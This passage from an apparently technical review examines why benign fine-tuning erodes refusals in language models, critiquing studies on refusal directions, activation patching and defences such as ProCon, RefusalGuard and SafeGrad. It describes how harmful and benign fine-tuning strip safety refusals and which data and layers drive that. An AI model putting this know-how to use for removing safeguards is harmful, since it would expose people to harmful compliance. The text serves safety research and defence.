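Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a list of refusal tokens and $\mathcal{C}$ a list of compliance tokens, so the margin $m_\ell$ is positive when the refusal logits are higher than the compliance logits. In the aligned model, the margin on harmful requests became positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logits rose earlier and ended higher. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal survives and that compliance merely outweighs it. The rising refusal logits only weakly support this, because token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the difference here had changed sign.

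They then copied the state at one layer from one model into the other, on the same request, and measured the final margin:

$$E_\ell = \frac{m_{\text{after copy}} - m_{\text{receiver}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{receiver}}}.$$

Copying the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, and the reverse copy made the aligned model's margin negative. Each margin is an average over the harmful requests. An effect of 1 means that the copy transferred the whole difference between the source model, which supplies the state, and the receiver, which takes it in.

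A copy at the last layer restores nearly everything by construction, so the 96.9% is less decisive than it sounds. Only the normalisation and the output matrix come after that layer. If fine-tuning had left them unchanged, the figure would have been exactly 100%, whatever had gone wrong in the layers below. The experiment does show that changes to these two components account for only about 3% of the shift.

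Copies at earlier layers are more informative. Guo and colleagues found that the effect grew with depth and became dominant at the final layer, which they take to be the main cause. But the effect would grow somewhat with depth under almost any explanation. If all 32 layers contributed equally to the damage, a copy at layer 16 would restore about half of the margin and a copy at layer 32 all of it. A weak effect in the middle could mean that the damage happens later, or that the fine-tuned model's later layers bring in altered information from earlier tokens, which a copy at one position does not repair. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* copied the complete state of a layer instead. This restored refusals from around layer 15 in the same Llama model, although the fine-tuning in that case was harmful. This result and the early divergence in Cao and colleagues' probes make it doubtful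 that the last layer causes most of the damage.

### Repair with a few refusals

Refusals also come back after very little training. In both Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance down to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. After the 50-example repair, most scores for general ability had moved by only a few points, but accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 10.6 points in one Llama version and 13.0 in one Qwen version. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests. *Safety at One Shot* reports that repair with a single refusal works regardless of how many harmful examples caused the damage.

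The quick repair of refusals suggests that fine-tuning leaves intact most of what the model needs to refuse. But a model might quickly learn to refuse even if none of its safety training survived, since base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones quite well. Giving the same ten examples to a base model would show how much of the recovery depends on surviving safety training.

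Guo and colleagues also restored refusals without training, by starting the answer with a fixed refusal opening such as "I'm sorry". After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this lowered harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. They argue that the model must have kept its knowledge about safety, because the opening adds none.

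This inference is too strong, because in Qi, Panda and colleagues' tests a similar opening worked just as well on the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training. The opening test therefore confirms that much depends on the first words, but it is poor evidence about what survives inside the model. The gap between the two versions is more informative, because they received the same opening and the same benign data, yet one still complied with a third of the requests. The larger amount of refusal training therefore seems to have affected more than the first words.

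### Holding the refusal direction in place

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues tested the refusal direction by restraining it during training. They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. They measured the direction's drift by its cosine with the original. The drift grew with depth in the two Llama models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2, but it was strong in the deep layers of all three.

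Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\left|\,r_\ell^{\top}h_{\ell,j}(\theta)-r_\ell^{\top}h_{\ell,j}(\theta_0)\right|.$$

For every layer $\ell$ and answer token $j$, the penalty compares the state's projection onto the original refusal direction $r_\ell$ with its value before fine-tuning. The state can move freely in every other direction. A light penalty ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) was used throughout training, while a strong one (1 or 2) was used for some extra epochs at the start, followed by ordinary training.

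The next table shows harmful compliance, followed by accuracy on the reasoning task. The compliance rates are measured by searching for stock phrases and averaged over two sets of direct requests and four jailbreak methods. SWAT is a competing method that shifts more of the early learning to the modules least important for safety, without using a refusal direction.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
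|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 / 41.6% | 5.7 / 73.6% | 18.9 / 63.4% |
| Ordinary | 61.2 / 66.0% | 71.3 / 76.6% | 69.1 / 75.0% |
| Light penalty, last layer only | 48.3 / 66.8% | 69.7 / 76.0% | 46.1 / 75.0% |
| Light penalty, all layers | 28.8 / 66.2% | 62.7 / 76.4% | 36.3 / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5 / 66.4% | 37.9 / 77.0% | 33.5 / 75.6% |
| SWAT | 27.8 / 66.8% | 31.4 / 76.4% | 55.9 / 75.4% |
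| Strong penalty at the start, with 1,000 safety examples | 12.9 / 67.0% | 9.2 / 76.2% | 17.6 / 76.0% |

The strong early penalty prevented between half and three-quarters of the rise in harmful compliance without hurting task performance. A strong penalty throughout training protected refusals better than a light one, but the models learned less. The last row is weaker evidence about the direction because the added examples also teach refusal. On Llama-2, they lowered compliance to 35.3% without any penalty.

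These are the best results so far for the claim that benign fine-tuning weakens refusals by way of the refusal direction. Testing the same penalty on a random direction would make the evidence much stronger, because restraints with no specific target can also preserve refusals. Learning-rate warmup did so in Qi, Panda and colleagues' benign runs. In Guo and colleagues' tests with 5,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen2.5 had 9.1% harmful compliance after LoRA and 57.9% after full fine-tuning, though the learning rates differed. SWAT, which doesn't use the refusal direction, beat the strong early penalty on Llama-3.

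The timing of the penalty raises a similar doubt. Most of the protection lasted through ten epochs of ordinary training after the penalty ended, and keeping a very light penalty on made little consistent difference. So the direction needs only a gentler start rather than constant protection. A gentler start would also help if unexpected openings and large first steps caused the damage.

It is also odd that the penalty works on purely benign data. It restrains the states of benign examples, but Cao and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning moves only harmful requests along their probe's direction. The conflict may arise because the penalty applies to answer tokens, while Cao and colleagues measured states at the end of the template. Otherwise, the penalty must restrain harmful requests indirectly, through weights that both kinds of text use.

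Restraining only the last layer protected refusals much less than restraining all layers, and on Llama-3 it hardly helped. This fits poorly with the idea that most of the damage comes from the last layer. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a penalty summed over all layers is also much larger.

### Blocking edits along refusal directions

Asif and Amiri protect several refusal directions at once. Their interference measure is the share of the task gradient's shift $\Delta h$, in the state for a harmful request, that lies along these directions, which the columns of $B$ span:

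$$\text{Interf} = \frac{\lVert BB^{\top}\Delta h\rVert}{\lVert \Delta h\rVert}.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, interference rose from 0.12 to 0.46 over 1,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning, while harmful compliance rose from 7% to 41%. The share of the shift's squared length inside the refusal directions rose from about 1% to 21%. With four directions in a state of 4,096 dimensions, a random shift would give an interference of about 0.03. The formula approximates the shift by the gradient at the harmful request's own state, so unlike gradient overlap, it leaves out whether something learned on one example carries over to another.

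Their method, RefusalGuard, freezes all of the model's weights and trains small modules that edit its internal states, turning $h$ into $\tilde h$. A penalty discourages edits along the refusal directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert B_\ell B_\ell^{\top}(\tilde h_\ell - h_\ell)\big\rVert^2.$$

This may preserve refusal of harmful requests even if the training data contains none. Each module can change the state only along a small fixed set of directions. If training makes those directions perpendicular to the refusal directions, the module cannot move the state along the refusal directions at that layer for any request, harmful or harmless. The change could still weaken refusal through its effect on later layers.

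Most of the tests used ten harmful examples. After LoRA training on them, Llama-3.1 complied with 69 to 75% of the requests in three harmful sets, and RefusalGuard kept this at 2% or less. RefusalGuard also lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9 points on mathematics, general instructions and ARC, a reasoning benchmark. However, when the training data is harmful, a model preserves its refusals by not learning the behavior in the data, so a method that let the model learn very little would also look safe.

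The benign runs do not have that problem. The table shows the range of harmful compliance across the same three sets of requests, with accuracy on the training task after the slash.

| Model and benign data | LoRA | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 34–39 / 81.0% | 3.5–5.0 / 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 33–38 / 79.2% | 4.0–5.2 / 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenOrca | 34.5–39.5 / 82.7% | 4.8–5.5 / 80.4% |
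| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 39–46 / 78.0% | 5.0–7.0 / 74.3% |

The models learned nearly as much as under LoRA and kept most of their refusals. RefusalGuard differs from LoRA in two ways, the penalty and the frozen weights, and only the harmful runs separate their effects. In those runs, harmful compliance was 41% without the penalty ($\lambda=0$), 12% at $\lambda=0.1$ and 7% at $\lambda=0.5$, while the utility score fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and then 0.749. So the penalty itself reduces compliance, at least with harmful data. Even without it, 41% is well below the roughly 70% under LoRA, which suggests that the change of method also reduced compliance. As with ProCon, no run penalised an equal number of random directions.

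The LoRA figures are puzzling because three very different datasets weakened refusals by almost the same amount, whereas in Cao and colleagues' runs MedQA never weakened them, even in this Llama model. Until someone explains the disagreement, the size of RefusalGuard's benefit on benign data is uncertain.

### Removing the opposing part of the gradient

ProCon and RefusalGuard act on internal states. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, act on the overlap itself. At every step they compute the task gradient $g$ and a safety gradient $g_s$, which would keep the model's predictions on harmful requests close to those of the original model. If the inner product of the two is negative, they remove the opposing part:

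$$g' = g - \frac{\langle g, g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s.$$

The result is perpendicular to $g_s$, so a plain gradient step along it would leave the safety loss unchanged to first order. The model then trains on $g'+\rho\,g_s$, which adds some safety training at every step. AdamW rescales each parameter's share of the update, so the cancellation is only approximate.

SafeGrad removes much the same negative overlap with refusals that raises a benign example's two-sided score, but it recomputes the overlap as the model changes. If this overlap is why benign data weakens refusals, removing it should prevent the damage.

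The researchers instead tested mixtures of benign and harmful data, fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 sentiment classification examples, of which 5 to 25% were harmful. Averaged over the mixtures, 49.4% of answers were unsafe after ordinary training and 4.0% after SafeGrad. Task accuracy was 94.3% and 93.7%, respectively. Results were similar on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

SafeGrad's reported measurements suggest that removing the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient would have little effect on benign data. The cosine between the two gradients was −0.16 when all of the data was harmful, −0.05 when a quarter of it was, and +0.02 when none of it was. Purely benign data therefore produced no opposition to remove on average, so if it still weakened refusals, only the added safety training could have prevented that. The results with less harmful data are consistent with this.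 When 5% of the data was harmful, mixing safety examples into the training data worked as well as SafeGrad (3.1% for mixing, 3.3% for SafeGrad). SafeGrad had a large advantage only with more harmful data (37.5% for mixing, 4.2% for SafeGrad when a quarter was harmful).

Even that advantage may not come from the deletion alone, because SafeGrad also used a better safety loss. With an ordinary loss on refusals, SafeGrad reached 11.7%, compared with 4.4% for the full method. The main ablations never test the new loss without the deletion, so the deletion's separate contribution is unknown.

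Individual examples can strongly oppose refusals even when the average is +0.02, and sentiment labels are not typical of benign data. The NeuronGuard study and Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, both found that the two gradients often oppose each other. A good test would apply the deletion, without any added safety training, to the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues ranked highest. If most of the damage disappeared, that would suggest that overlap with refusals helps cause the damage as well as predict it. If the damage remained, the first-order account would be doubtful even for the data it describes best.

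### Protections that backfire

A protective method's success with harmful data does not reliably predict its success with benign data. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several protective methods on entirely benign medical and financial data, and some made harmful compliance much worse. The rate before fine-tuning was 4.5%.

| Method | What it does | Medical | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
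| None | Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.0% | 81.0% |
| Vaccine | Trains against disturbances to the model's embeddings | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| SAP | Disturbs states as directed by a probe for harm | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| RepNoise | Turns representations of harmful content into noise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights with high Fisher information | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| The paper's own method | Holds predictions and the most affected layers near the original | 4.0% | 2.0% |

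According to the explanation offered for Vaccine, the method disturbs the embeddings along the gradient of the task loss. This would teach the model to resist harmful examples when the data contains them, but push it towards harmful behaviour when the data contains none. SAP depends on a probe that never responds to benign data, so its disturbances become arbitrary on such data. Both methods derive their signal of harm from the training data, and benign data provides no such signal. SafeGrad is less exposed to this problem because its safety gradient comes from a separate set of harmful requests.

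Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is relevant to the curvature account because it protects the weights to which the old behaviour is most sensitive. It barely helped in finance. This is evidence against a simple version of the account if the Fisher information was computed from refusals, but much weaker evidence if it was computed from general text.

The study's own method searches for the small disturbance that would move the model's predictions furthest from the original model's, and trains the model to resist it. It also penalises drift in the layers that change most, which were layers 28 to 32 for the finance and code datasets but 18 to 22 for medicine. A protection fixed to one band of layers could therefore miss the damage from another dataset. The model's internal states hardly changed by a standard similarity measure (above 0.988 out of 1), which the study presents as evidence that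 the failure lies in the output rather than the representations. But this measure compares whole sets of states, so it could easily miss a shift along one direction.

### Comparing high- and low-overlap data under protection

A structure can matter for refusals even if protecting it fails to preserve them. *Safety Anchor* (2026) argues that large models have so much redundancy that harmful training can weaken refusals by changing unprotected parts. Similarly, when researchers froze the earlier layers, refusals broke in the later ones. *Safety Anchor* instead constrains the last step of the model.

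Blocking Poppi and Lukas's reversion direction halved the damage from benign data, and so did ProCon's strong early penalty in all three models. Both directions may carry some of the damage. But neither experiment used overlap to choose its data, so neither can show what overlap detects. Suppose every benign example weakens the refusal direction by the same amount, and high-overlap examples do extra damage through some other route. Protecting the direction would then preserve many refusals but leave the difference between high- and low-overlap data unchanged.

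To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune on both kinds of data with and without the same protection. The made-up figures below show harmful compliance under the two possible outcomes.

| Training | High overlap | Low overlap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Protection, if the score detects the structure | 22% | 18% | 4 points |
| Protection, if the score detects something else | 45% | 6% | 39 points |

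The protection must not be so strong that any gap disappears whatever its cause, as happens when RefusalGuard holds every benign run at or below 7%. Using a moderate penalty, or measuring the probability of a refusal instead of counting refusals, would avoid this.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. Guo and colleagues compared low-overlap with random examples but did not protect any structure. Reddy and colleagues removed high-overlap examples from the data, which also leaves every structure in the model free to change. Springer and colleagues' curvature study comes closest, because it used the same gradient-matched and random Alpaca examples for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. On Llama-3.2-3B, the gap in harmfulness was 1.94 points on the five-point scale under full fine-tuning and disappeared under LoRA. But LoRA restricts every update rather than protecting anything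 specific to refusal, and both LoRA models stayed so close to the original that there was little damage to compare. On Qwen3-1.7B, where LoRA did allow real damage, the gap shrank only from 0.76 to 0.47.

The missing experiment would take little compute. The highest- and lowest-scoring sets from He et al. have 100 examples each, and ProCon needs only the original refusal direction. Fine-tuning on each set with ProCon's penalty on that direction, and again with the penalty on a random direction, would test the refusal-direction explanation more directly than anything published so far.
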